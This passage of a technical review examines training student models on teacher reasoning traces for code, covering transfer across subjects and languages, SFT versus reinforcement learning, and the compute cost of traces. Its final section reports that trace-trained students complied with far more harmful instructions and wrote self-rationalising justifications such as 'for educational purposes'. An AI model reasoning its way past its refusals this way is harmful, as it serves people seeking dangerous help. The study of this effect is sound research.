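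The evidence on hard contest problems is less direct. *Think Like Human Developers* (2025) describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on reasoning built from LeetCode discussions, in versions ranging from raw posts to polished step-by-step chains. None of the resulting models solved any hard LiveCodeBench problems, and scores on easy ones changed by less than 10%. OpenCodeReasoning's 32B student, also a Qwen2.5 model, solved 31.5% of the hard problems in that paper's LiveCodeBench test after training on 736,712 long traces. Long traces may explain the difference, but so may the teacher, the amount of data or the choice of test problems.

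OpenCodeReasoning could be used to make the missing comparison. A researcher would train one student on the full dataset and another on the same answers with the traces deleted, tuning the answer-only student separately. The researcher would then test both on recent contest problems of each difficulty, with and without thinking. Results so far suggest that the two would score about the same on the easiest problems, and that the trace-trained student would do better on the hard ones if it can think during the test. Published work does not yet show how much better.

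## Tests on code unlike the training data

A student model can do well on problems like its training examples by reusing their solutions. Problems that differ from the training set are a better test of whether traces have taught it to reason. A code test can be out of distribution because its problems are newer or harder, need another programming language, or involve a different kind of task. It can also be out of distribution because the student trained on another subject, such as mathematics.

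Three studies together cover these five cases. Ahmad and colleagues tested OpenCodeReasoning students on recent contest problems and, in a side experiment, across programming languages. Naik, Baghel and colleagues (2025), in *MetaLint*, trained a small model to find violations of coding rules, then tested it on new and harder rules. Ren and colleagues trained students on mathematics and tested them on programming.

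| What changes | Study | Training examples | Test | Student trained without traces? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Ahmad and colleagues | Contest problems from public collections | Contest problems from August 2024 to February 2025 | No |
| Programming language | Ahmad and colleagues | C++ solutions | Problems to solve in Python | No |
| Task | Naik and colleagues | Breaches of 50 coding rules | Breaches of other rules | Yes |
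| Difficulty | Naik and colleagues | Rules that a simple tool can check | Rules that depend on what the code is for | Yes |
| Subject | Ren and colleagues | Mathematics | Contest programming | Yes |

Ren and colleagues used a version of LiveCodeBench with 511 problems, the number that Jain and colleagues had collected by May 2024. The Qwen3 models in the experiment came out about a year later, and their original training may have included some of those problems. The experiment therefore tests transfer between subjects, but not performance on new problems.

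### Mathematics traces tested on code

The training set had 20,480 mathematics problems. Qwen3-32B, with thinking on, wrote several responses to each, and Ren and colleagues kept one that reached the correct answer. The matching set without traces had only the short worked solutions. Ren and colleagues trained every student from a base model for eight passes through its data, then sampled three programs for each LiveCodeBench problem, with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

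They also trained students on traces for Countdown, a number game described below:

| Student | Before training (%) | Mathematics with traces (%) | Mathematics without traces (%) | Countdown with traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.1 | 7.0 | 8.6 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.6 | 24.4 | 22.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.1 | 31.0 | 31.8 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.5 | 55.1 | 40.3 | 43.8 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 17.6 | 26.0 | 17.9 | 22.1 |

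Training on mathematics solutions with reasoning traces raised the 14B student's code score by 17.6 points, while training on the same solutions without traces raised it by 2.8. The 14.8-point gap is about 76 problems. Chance would produce a far smaller gap, since three training runs on the traces with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Traces also helped InternLM2.5-20B, whose score barely changed without them.

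With Qwen3-8B, the student trained without traces scored 0.8 points higher, a difference of about four problems. Traces made no measurable difference to this student's code, but they raised its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest from 12.0% to 47.7%.

The 14B student's lead also reflects extra computation during the test. It wrote about 12,500 tokens per code problem, compared with 1,100 for the student trained without traces. Ren and colleagues did not test the students with thinking turned off, so we can't tell how much of the lead would remain.

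Training students on short human-written solutions to the same questions, taken from the NuminaMath collection, lowered the code scores to 20.4% for Qwen3-14B, 7.9% for Qwen3-8B and 3.9% for InternLM2.5-20B. The solutions vary in quality, and some leave out steps. The 8B student then wrote an average of 13,800 tokens per code problem, even though the solutions it had learned from were short, so many of its responses probably failed to stop.

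The choice of baseline can therefore create an apparent benefit from traces. The traces would seem to raise the 8B student's score by 23 points when compared with human solutions, but they gave no improvement over the teacher's own solutions.

### A dip before the recovery

A researcher who stopped training early would have reached a different conclusion about the 14B student. Ren and colleagues tested it throughout the eight passes through the data. They did the same for a student trained on code traces. One pass takes 80 updates to the student's parameters:

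| Passes through the data | Mathematics with traces (%) | Tokens per response | Mathematics without traces (%) | Code with traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5 | 765 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.25 | 14.8 | 14,600 | not reported | 32.0 |
| 0.5 | 37.4 | 22,100 | 36.7 | 16.2 |
| 1 | 43.3 | 18,200 | 35.9 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 48.3 | 15,700 | 40.3 | 56.6 |
| 4 | 53.8 | 12,900 | 40.4 | 64.7 |
| 8 | 55.1 | 12,500 | 40.3 | 66.9 |

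The score on code fell by more than half within a quarter of a pass through the training data, while responses became about 19 times as long. Responses became shorter as the score recovered. In one example from the middle of the dip, a student recognised several times that its approach to a geometry problem was not working, but it never switched to a simpler one and ran out of tokens. The fully trained student made an arithmetic error on the same problem, found it by checking against a second method and corrected it.

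The dip resembles the valley seen in small students trained on too few traces. The valley studies varied the number of examples, whereas here the number stayed the same and the student recovered with more training.

The dip may explain why some earlier studies found little transfer from mathematics to other subjects. When Ren and colleagues repeated the single-pass schedule of one such study, the code score rose only from 37.5% to 42.2%. With a learning rate one-fifth as high, it fell to 34.4%. The student trained on code traces was also no better at code after one pass than before training, although it eventually gained 29 points.

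Two students each trained for 640 updates with the same small batch size. One saw 2,500 examples eight times and scored 51.7%, while the other saw all 20,480 examples once and scored 45.4%, so repetition helped more than variety at this scale. A third student, which saw all the examples eight times in larger batches, scored highest at 55.1%.

More training eventually does harm if the learning rate is too high. Ren and colleagues doubled the learning rate, held it constant and trained for 16 passes. The code score peaked at 51.3% after four passes and ended at 30.9%, below where it started. The student was still good at mathematics, with a final score of 90.7% on MATH-500. With the normal learning rate, lowered gradually, the code score reached 58.0% after 16 passes.

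### A number game

In Countdown, the player combines three or four numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. With 4, 6 and 25 and a target of 49, a trace might start with 25 × 4 = 100, show that the remaining 6 can't bring it down to 49, then backtrack and end with 4 × 6 + 25. The game involves no programming and almost no mathematics beyond arithmetic. Its traces mostly demonstrate trying something, checking it and giving it up.

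Qwen3-32B wrote traces for about 20,000 of these puzzles. Training on the traces raised the 14B student's code score by 6.3 points, more than twice the gain from real mathematics problems without traces. Four of the five students in the first table did better on code after Countdown traces than after mathematics solutions without traces. The exception was the 1.7B student, which got worse with every kind of training.

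Ren and colleagues conclude that the procedures in the traces can carry over to other subjects even when the content does not. On "Backspace", a student could apply the same procedures by trying to compare the strings from the start, testing that approach on "ababa" and giving it up. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the procedures, because it has no student trained on Countdown answers alone. The Countdown student also wrote about five times as many tokens per code problem as the student trained on mathematics without traces, so part of its gain may come from writing more before answering.

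At least for the 14B student, the gain was 6.3 points, compared with 17.6 from mathematics traces. Mathematics problems probably require a wider range of reasoning, and the knowledge in them may also help.

### Training on code traces

Ren and colleagues also trained the 14B student on 20,480 code examples from an OpenThoughts dataset, with traces by QwQ-32B. It scored 66.9% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 55.1% for the student trained on mathematics traces. The student's gain over its score before training was about 60% as large with mathematics traces as with code traces.

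Training on code traces also improved mathematics performance, raising the AIME score from 14.7% to 60.3%, not far below the 66.0% from mathematics traces.

The 11.8-point advantage of code traces can't be attributed to the subject alone, because the teachers also differed. The code experiment also has no student trained without traces, in either the main results or the appendices, so all the controlled evidence on LiveCodeBench comes from students trained on mathematics or Countdown. The 14.8-point gap can't be applied directly to students trained on code, because code solutions without traces might teach a student more than mathematics solutions without traces do.

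### From one programming language to another

Most of a coding trace is about the method for solving the problem, which is the same in any programming language. Traces for C++ solutions should therefore help a student model write Python, and an experiment with OpenCodeReasoning suggests that they do.

Ahmad and colleagues used R1 to generate about 356,000 C++ responses in addition to the 736,712 Python ones. They trained student models on each set and on both together. The IOI score is the most common total in eight runs on informatics olympiad problems, which require C++.

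| Student | Training data | LiveCodeBench, in Python (pass@1, %) | CodeContests (pass@1, %) | IOI score, in C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | Python | 59.4 | 23.6 | 145.5 |
| 14B | C++ | 54.2 | 18.0 | 153.5 |
| 14B | Both | 59.7 | 23.4 | 153.5 |
| 32B | Python | 61.7 | 24.4 | 145.5 |
| 32B | C++ | 60.6 | 21.0 | 168.5 |
| 32B | Both | 61.5 | 25.5 | 175.5 |

On Python tests, the 32B student trained only on C++ came within 1.1 points of the one trained on Python. The 14B student trained only on C++ scored 5.2 points below its Python-trained counterpart. The C++ set is less than half the size of the Python set, which could account for some or all of the loss. Adding C++ to the Python data did not improve the LiveCodeBench scores.

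The students also transferred from Python to C++, but the IOI scores are too coarse to show how well. The 14B and 32B students trained on Python got identical totals, and 153.5 appears twice in the table.

This is a mild shift, because the training and test problems are the same kind of contest problem and Qwen2.5 models could already write both languages before being trained on any traces. Ahmad and colleagues did not train a student on the C++ programs alone, so it isn't clear that the traces caused the transfer. The programs might have been enough, since a C++ solution also shows the method.

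### New rules and harder rules

A linter reads code and flags breaches of a set of rules. Some rules are easy to check automatically, such as a ban on writing passwords directly into the code, but others depend on what the code is for. For example, Python's guidelines recommend `secrets.choice` over `random.choice` for anything that affects security, but `random.choice` is fine in a dice game.

Naik and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, which can run with or without thinking, to list the lines in a code file that break a rule. The prompt contains the file and the rule, written in plain English. The correct lists for about 53,000 training examples came from Ruff, a Python linter.

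For training with traces, the student model, Qwen3-4B, wrote five responses to each example itself. Naik and colleagues kept a response only if its final list matched Ruff's exactly. They trained the model first with SFT, then with preference optimisation, in which it learns to favour the better of two of its own responses, as scored against Ruff.

The model was tested on rules from the training set, on new but similar rules ("near transfer") and on quite different ones ("far transfer"). A separate test used 536 examples based on 15 of Python's official proposals, which Ruff can't check. The table gives F-scores, which balance missed violations against false alarms, for detecting whether a file breaks a rule.

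| Version of Qwen3-4B | Rules seen in training | Near transfer | Far transfer | Harder rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No traces: before training | 21.7 | 33.5 | 37.6 | 25.9 |
| No traces: after SFT | 82.8 | 37.5 | 39.0 | 13.8 |
| No traces: after both stages | 83.4 | 77.9 | 77.9 | 70.4 |
| Traces: before training | 63.2 | 91.3 | 76.2 | 53.5 |
| Traces: after SFT | 79.5 | 91.4 | 87.7 | 49.7 |
| Traces: after both stages | 85.3 | 94.4 | 88.9 | 64.7 |

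SFT without traces raised the score by 61 points on familiar rules but by only 1.4 points on quite different rules. With traces, the gains were 16.3 and 11.5 points. Training on traces therefore taught the model more that it could use on new rules than training on answers alone did.

Before any training, turning thinking on raised the far-transfer score from 37.6 to 76.2, which accounts for much of the difference between the two versions. The gain of 11.5 is the better measure of what the traces added.

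Traces did not produce transfer from easy rules to harder ones. SFT lowered the score on the harder rules by 12.1 points without traces and by 3.8 points with them.

Preference optimisation reversed the damage, and the version without traces gained more from it and finished with the higher F-score. That version found 70% of the breaches, compared with 50% for the version with traces, but it also raised a false alarm on 24.5% of the files with no breach, compared with 5.1%. Naik and colleagues attribute the missed breaches partly to the reasoning model reading the rules too narrowly, overthinking and skipping lines.

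These results are about reading code, and a student model that writes programs might behave differently. Naik and colleagues also trained models for Java rules, but they used Java examples, so their Java results do not measure transfer between languages.

### Whether supervised fine-tuning only memorises

MetaLint's results without traces fit the popular claim that "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", which Chu and colleagues made in 2025 (RL is reinforcement learning). The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the claim to experiments on navigation tasks and a card game called Points24, in which performance on unfamiliar versions kept declining as SFT continued. Players in Points24 combine four cards by arithmetic to make 24, so the game is nearly the same as Countdown. Ren and colleagues point out that Chu and colleagues trained without long traces.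 Training on Countdown with long traces improved a student's programming.

Lin (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) generalized poorly partly because every training prompt was worded the same way, which made the student depend on that wording. Training on step-by-step reasoning improved transfer to harder problems, such as larger grids in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and card sums with five cards. SFT with both step-by-step reasoning and varied prompts matched or beat reinforcement learning. None of these tasks involves writing code.

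There is less evidence on code. In *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), ordinary SFT on 10,000 selected responses lowered Qwen2.5-3B's average on MultiPL-E, a set of short programming tasks in many languages, from 40.05% to 39.10%. SFT with a reweighted loss raised it to 41.84%. A drop of about one point is too small to show memorisation, and Ren and colleagues note that the responses in that study were of uneven quality.

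Ren and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning on the same mathematics questions as the student trained on traces, and for the same number of updates (640). It reached 43.1% or 44.0% on LiveCodeBench, depending on how they rewarded the format of its answers, while the student reached 55.1%. Reinforcement learning did transfer from mathematics to code, but less. The student had an advantage, because it learned from a stronger teacher's finished traces, while the other model had to discover good reasoning by itself. Ren and colleagues also warn that they did not match the total computation of the two methods.

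Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tried to compare reinforcement learning and SFT on equal amounts of data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other tasks, in areas such as science, planning and multilingual reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did worse. SFT came close when it used as many correct solutions to each problem as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000 in all. It matched reinforcement learning after they added about 98,000 incorrect solutions, which made the total number of solutions equal too.

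There is a mathematical reason to expect the number of correct solutions to matter. As in the argument for filtering a model's own traces, SFT on its correct solutions moves its parameters, on average, in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(x)$, where $P_\theta(x)$ is its chance of solving problem $x$. Simple reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, moves them in the direction

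$$\nabla_\theta P_\theta(x) = P_\theta(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(x)$$

For a single problem, SFT and reinforcement learning update the model in the same direction, but reinforcement learning gives more weight to problems that the model solves more often. SFT gives problems the same weights if the number of correct solutions to each one is proportional to how often the model solves it. The match is only approximate in Hou and colleagues' experiment, because other models wrote the solutions and reinforcement learning draws new ones as the model changes. The match also doesn't explain why the incorrect solutions helped. Hou and colleagues suggest that they contain correct intermediate steps.

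The best SFT result beat reinforcement learning. In its training data, 90% of the solutions came from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from Qwen3-14B. SFT could pass on the ability to generalise, but a developer would first need a model trained with reinforcement learning to write most of the data.

Some of the score gaps in this debate may also come from formatting. On MMLU-Pro, a test whose questions have up to ten options, the student trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1%. Guessing would score about 10%, so the scoring software probably could not find most of the student's answers.

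### How far student size explains the results

Size best explains the smallest students' failures. After training on mathematics traces, the 1.7B student wrote an average of 28,900 tokens per code problem, so most of its responses probably hit the 32,768-token limit. Larger students wrote less, averaging 22,200 tokens at 4B, 17,200 at 8B and 12,500 at 14B. On one mathematics problem, the 1.7B student found the right candidates early, then wrote dozens of times that it should check them, until it ran out of tokens.

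Ren and colleagues also compared how well the trained 1.7B and 14B students predicted 11 long training traces. The 14B student's advantage was concentrated in words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction. Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that the 1.7B student learned the calculations but not when to reconsider. But the sample is small, and the 14B student predicted most tokens better.

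Above about 4 billion parameters, size is a poor guide. Ren and colleagues trained several other students on mathematics traces, and also repeated the Qwen3 experiments with R1 as the teacher:

| Student | Teacher | LiveCodeBench before (%) | LiveCodeBench after (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-32B | 9.4 | 7.7 | −1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-32B | 15.7 | 24.3 | +8.6 |
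| Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-32B | 17.6 | 45.1 | +27.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 43.8 | +36.0 |
| Gemma3-27B | Qwen3-32B | 4.7 | 21.5 | +16.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | R1 | 29.1 | 42.1 | +13.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | R1 | 37.5 | 56.9 | +19.4 |

Granite-4.1-8B, an IBM model, gained 36 points, while Gemma3-27B, a Google model more than three times its size, gained 17. Part of Granite's gain may have come from learning to present its answers properly. Before training, it solved 74.5% of MATH-500 but only 7.8% of the code problems, which is strangely low for a model that good at mathematics.

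Ren and colleagues argue that a model's capability matters more than its number of parameters, and that capability depends on what it learned before fine-tuning. InternLM2.5-20B is larger than Qwen3-14B but started far behind it and gained less. But the starting score doesn't predict the gain either. Qwen2.5-14B started level with InternLM2.5-20B and gained 27.5 points, compared with 8.4 for InternLM2.5-20B.

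The results with R1 also weaken the conclusion that traces don't help an 8B student with code. Ren and colleagues say that changing the teacher makes only a modest difference, which is true of the 14B student. But the 8B student gained 13.0 points from R1's mathematics traces, compared with 1.9 from Qwen3-32B's. Its responses were about 3,400 tokens shorter, so it may have finished more of them. Ren and colleagues did not train an 8B student on R1's solutions without the traces, so part of the gain could have come from the solutions.

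## What traces cost

Even where traces help, training on them takes far longer than training on programs, and the trained student writes a long trace each time someone uses it. Training on traces can also make a student more likely to comply with harmful requests.

### Training on shortened traces

Griot and colleagues measured how much computing a developer can save by shortening the traces before training. Their teachers were Qwen3.5-397B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and their four students had between 0.8 and 20 billion parameters. Each student trained on full traces and on two rewritten versions, one by Llama-3.3-70B and a shorter one by Ministral-3-14B. All but the largest student also trained on answers alone. Most students trained both by full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, and with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. That made 48 runs, plus seven on traces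 cut off at the length of Ministral's versions.

The table shows the 9-billion-parameter student after full fine-tuning, with Qwen3.5-397B as the teacher:

| Training target | Training tokens (millions) | Accuracy, all benchmarks (%) | Accuracy, mathematics (%) | Average output (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full traces | 635 | 86.6 | 95.4 | 1,814 |
| Rewritten by Llama | 102 | 83.4 | 92.1 | 223 |
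| Rewritten by Ministral | 74 | 81.7 | 89.5 | 232 |
| Cut off | 74 | 83.0 | 61.5 | 370 |
| Answers only | 24 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 8,188 |

Across the whole study, rewriting cut the training tokens to between 12% and 30% of the original, and the students' typical reasoning became 3 to 19 times shorter. But full traces gave the highest overall accuracy for every combination of teacher, student and training method. In the table, the last 3.2 points of accuracy took about 1,600 extra tokens per question, or roughly 50,000 for each additional correct answer.

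Training time fell less than the token count. Training this student took 3.3 hours on full traces and 1.0 hour on Llama's rewritten versions, which had a sixth of the tokens. Those times leave out the work of rewriting the traces. *Abstract What Varies, Reuse Longer Patterns* (2026) tries to reduce that work by sharing compression decisions between traces that contain similar expressions.

Mistakes in the rewritten traces probably explain little of the lost accuracy. Griot and colleagues had gpt-oss-120B compare each rewritten trace with its original, and it rated about 98% of them faithful. The students more likely lost accuracy because the rewriting removed deliberation from the traces.

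None of the benchmarks involved programming, and a student model can often answer the multiple-choice questions from memory. The mathematics problems are the closest to code because they have to be worked out. On those problems, cutting traces off lowered the score by 34 points, while rewriting them lowered it by only 3 to 6. This difference is not visible in the overall average.

Training on answers alone gave the worst results, with a best overall score of 78.1% from the 9B student trained with LoRA. After full fine-tuning, the 9B and 0.8B students ran to the 8,192-token limit on 99.9% of questions. The 9B student still scored 55%, probably because it often gave its answer and then kept generating, while the 0.8B student scored 0.1%. The Llama student wrote two tokens per question and scored 18.1%.

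This instability comes as much from the training recipe as from the missing traces. Every student made one pass through its data, so the 9B answer-only run lasted 0.2 hours and included far fewer updates than the full-trace run. Griot and colleagues suggest that base models may need a different training set-up to learn to answer directly. An answer-only student with a tuned set-up would probably do better.

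### Outputs that run to the limit

A student can learn brevity from short traces. Students of all sizes trained on Llama's versions of the Qwen traces, which averaged 1,008 characters, typically wrote about 1,000 characters of reasoning. The 0.8B student was a partial exception. After full fine-tuning on these traces, 23.1% of its outputs hit the length limit. Its outputs averaged 2,097 tokens overall, while those that finished averaged 267.

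Long outputs can cancel the advantage of full traces. On mathematics, the Llama-3.1-8B student scored 67.1% after full fine-tuning on the Qwen teacher's full traces and 70.2% on Llama's shorter ones. With LoRA, the scores were 45.8% and 58.1%. The students trained on full traces hit the 8,192-token output limit on 6.1% of questions after full fine-tuning and 15.4% with LoRA, and these failures were concentrated on long calculations. A higher limit might have put the full traces ahead again.

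Students trained on traces also produce long reasoning on tasks that don't need it. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, Ren and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter student averaged 3,300 tokens per response after training on mathematics traces. Its counterpart trained on the same solutions without traces averaged 639 tokens and scored higher.

### Training on the first half of a trace

In *Distilling the Essence*, Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a training example that a student needs. They used ordinary SFT plus a loss term that pulls the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. They tested students of up to 8 billion parameters on two years of the AIME mathematics contest.

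In one experiment, the student read the whole example, but the loss covered only part of it. Accuracy was lowest when the loss covered only the final answer, and covering only the trace worked about as well as covering everything. Nearly all the benefit came from the trace term of the split loss, $\log p_\theta(r \mid x)$, and the answer term, $\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r)$, added little.

One reason is that the trace usually contains the answer already. In samples of 100 examples from two datasets, GPT-5.1 judged that the trace covered everything of substance in the final answer 89% and 93% of the time. The exceptions were mainly open-ended science and coding questions, so a final program may teach a student model more than a final mathematical answer.

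The other experiment trained students on only the first half of each example's tokens, which usually removes the end of the trace and the whole final answer. On average across five datasets and three teacher–student pairs, students kept about 91% of the accuracy they reached with full examples, with individual results between 75% and 99%. Training time halved. With an 8B teacher and a 4B student, peak memory fell from 68.2 to 36.6 GiB, which fits on a cheaper processor. Keeping the second half instead gave much lower accuracy.

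The first half may be enough because the model tends to first derive the correct answer near the middle of the trace, on average 47% to 67% of the way through, depending on the dataset. Much of the rest was checking and restating. The position of the answer also helps explain why Griot and colleagues' truncation did so much more damage on mathematics, since they kept only about an eighth of the training tokens and many of their traces must have stopped well before the solution.

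The saving is less attractive with plain SFT, which is how most code students are trained. In a test with one teacher–student pair and one dataset, a student trained on half the examples kept 74% and 80% of its accuracy on the two contests with plain SFT, compared with 86% and 88% with the combined loss.

Chen and colleagues leave code to future work, and there are reasons to expect a worse result for it. They used only examples under about 4,000 tokens, while DeepSeek's code examples averaged more than 7,000. Cutting off the second half would also remove the program from most examples, along with any practice in ending a trace.

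*Long-Chain Reasoning Distillation via Adaptive Prefix Alignment* (2026) chooses the cut separately for each trace. It tests whether the first half of the sentences is enough to solve the problem, moves the cut earlier if it is and later if it isn't, and repeats. A trace of 256 sentences needs about eight tests. In a trace for "Backspace", the cut should fall soon after the reasoning switches to comparing the strings from the end.

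### Shortening traces for code

Two methods for shortening code models' traces have been tested on programming tasks. *Pruning the Unsurprising* (2025) first keeps the steps that make a trace coherent, then chooses among the rest by the surprisal of each step's first token, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that a model gives the token. A predictable first token suggests that the step adds little. On a version of LiveCodeBench, the resulting model scored 36.2% and generated 23.5% fewer tokens than the strongest competing method.

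*SEER* starts from DeepSeek's 7B student, which can already reason. The student writes several responses to each problem, and the method selects concise, correct ones for further fine-tuning. Traces became 34.6% shorter on average across four software-engineering benchmarks, and performance improved. Fewer responses looped or ran out of tokens, which may account for part of the improvement.

These results are more encouraging than Griot and colleagues', where shortening always lowered overall accuracy. *ConMax* (2026) reports an intermediate result for a 7B student, with outputs 43% shorter than those of strong baselines and accuracy 0.7% lower. The code results don't show that a student can learn to reason from short traces alone, because *SEER* shortened the reasoning of a student that had already trained on long traces.

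### Tokens per solved problem

Ren and colleagues' tests on LiveCodeBench make it possible to estimate what a trace costs on code. Dividing a student's average output by its pass@1 gives the number of tokens it generates for each problem it solves. All the students below trained on the same mathematics problems and final solutions:

| Student | Training | Tokens per attempt | pass@1 (%) | Tokens generated per solved problem |
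|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Without traces | 1,100 | 40.3 | 2,700 |
| Qwen3-14B | With traces | 12,500 | 55.1 | 22,700 |
| Qwen3-8B | Without traces | 774 | 31.8 | 2,400 |
| Qwen3-8B | With traces | 17,200 | 31.0 | 55,500 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Without traces | 1,300 | 8.6 | 15,100 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | With traces | 28,900 | 7.0 | 412,900 |

The 14B student trained on traces generates about eight times as many tokens per solved problem as its counterpart. Each extra problem it solves costs

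$$\frac{12{,}500 - 1{,}100}{0.551 - 0.403} \approx 77{,}000$$

tokens. The two smaller students use far more tokens and solve no more problems, so for them these traces are pure cost.

Training adds to the bill. Suppose that each example has a 6,000-token trace and a 500-token worked answer, and that the student sees 20,480 examples eight times, as Ren and colleagues' students did. The total is then about 1.06 billion training tokens with traces and 82 million without. If the finished student attempts $N$ problems, the total per solved problem is

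$$\frac{T + N g}{N s}$$

where $T$ is the number of training tokens, $g$ the tokens generated per attempt and $s$ the pass@1. For the 14B student:

| Problems attempted | Tokens per solved problem, with traces | Tokens per solved problem, without traces |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 216,000 | 23,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 24,600 | 2,900 |

After about 85,000 attempts, the trace-trained student has generated more tokens than it trained on, so for a widely used model, shortening the student's outputs saves more compute than shortening its training run. This calculation assumes that training on a token takes as much compute as generating one, which is only a rough approximation. It also leaves out the teacher's compute, which is the same for both students because the teacher reasoned before writing the answers both learned from.

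The 14B student trained without traces could write 11 programs with the tokens that the trace-trained student uses on one attempt. It would solve as many problems as the trace-trained student if the ten extra programs solved a quarter of the problems that the first one missed, and if it submitted the right program each time. Ren and colleagues did not run this comparison.

### Weaker refusals

Ren and colleagues also tested their students on HEx-PHI, 300 harmful instructions in ten categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4.1 scored each final answer from 1 to 5, and they counted only a 5, full compliance, as harmful. They also searched the responses for self-rationalising text, in which a model justifies answering a harmful request, for example by describing it as "for educational purposes".

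| Qwen3-14B | Harmful compliance (%) | Responses with self-rationalising text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| Mathematics without traces | 23.3 | 31.0 |
| Mathematics with traces | 53.7 | 67.3 |

The student trained on traces complied with 161 of the 300 instructions, up from 60 before training. The student trained on the same problems and solutions without traces complied with 70, a rise small enough to be due to chance. Ren and colleagues found the same pattern in an 8B and a 20B student. The training set contained only mathematics, so the students did not learn to comply from harmful examples.

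The 14B student trained without traces did better on AlpacaEval than the one trained with them, yet it complied with harmful instructions far less often. Better instruction-following therefore can't explain the gap, though it might lead a student to answer harmful instructions more completely.

The evidence that self-rationalisation is the cause is weaker. The detector flags a response when its reasoning contains more than two phrases from a fixed list, such as legal caveats or claims of a hypothetical purpose. Longer reasoning has more room for such phrases, so some of the difference between 67.3% and 31.0% may come from length. During training on traces, the rates of self-rationalising text and harmful compliance rose and fell together (correlation of 0.98), but a change in response length or some other habit could have driven both.

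Ren and colleagues suspect that long traces teach a general habit of persisting. A student that learns to abandon a failed approach to "Backspace" and look for another may treat its reluctance to answer as one more obstacle to get around. They cite Yong and Bach, who reported in 2025 that training on harmless reasoning can lead models to reason their way past their safety training.

The students in this experiment started as base models, which have had little or no training in refusing requests. Ren and colleagues did not report the same test for their student trained on code traces. Two of the seven further cases they describe involve cyber abuse, the category closest to a code model's work. Griot and colleagues did not test refusals, so we don't know whether shorter traces would weaken refusals less.
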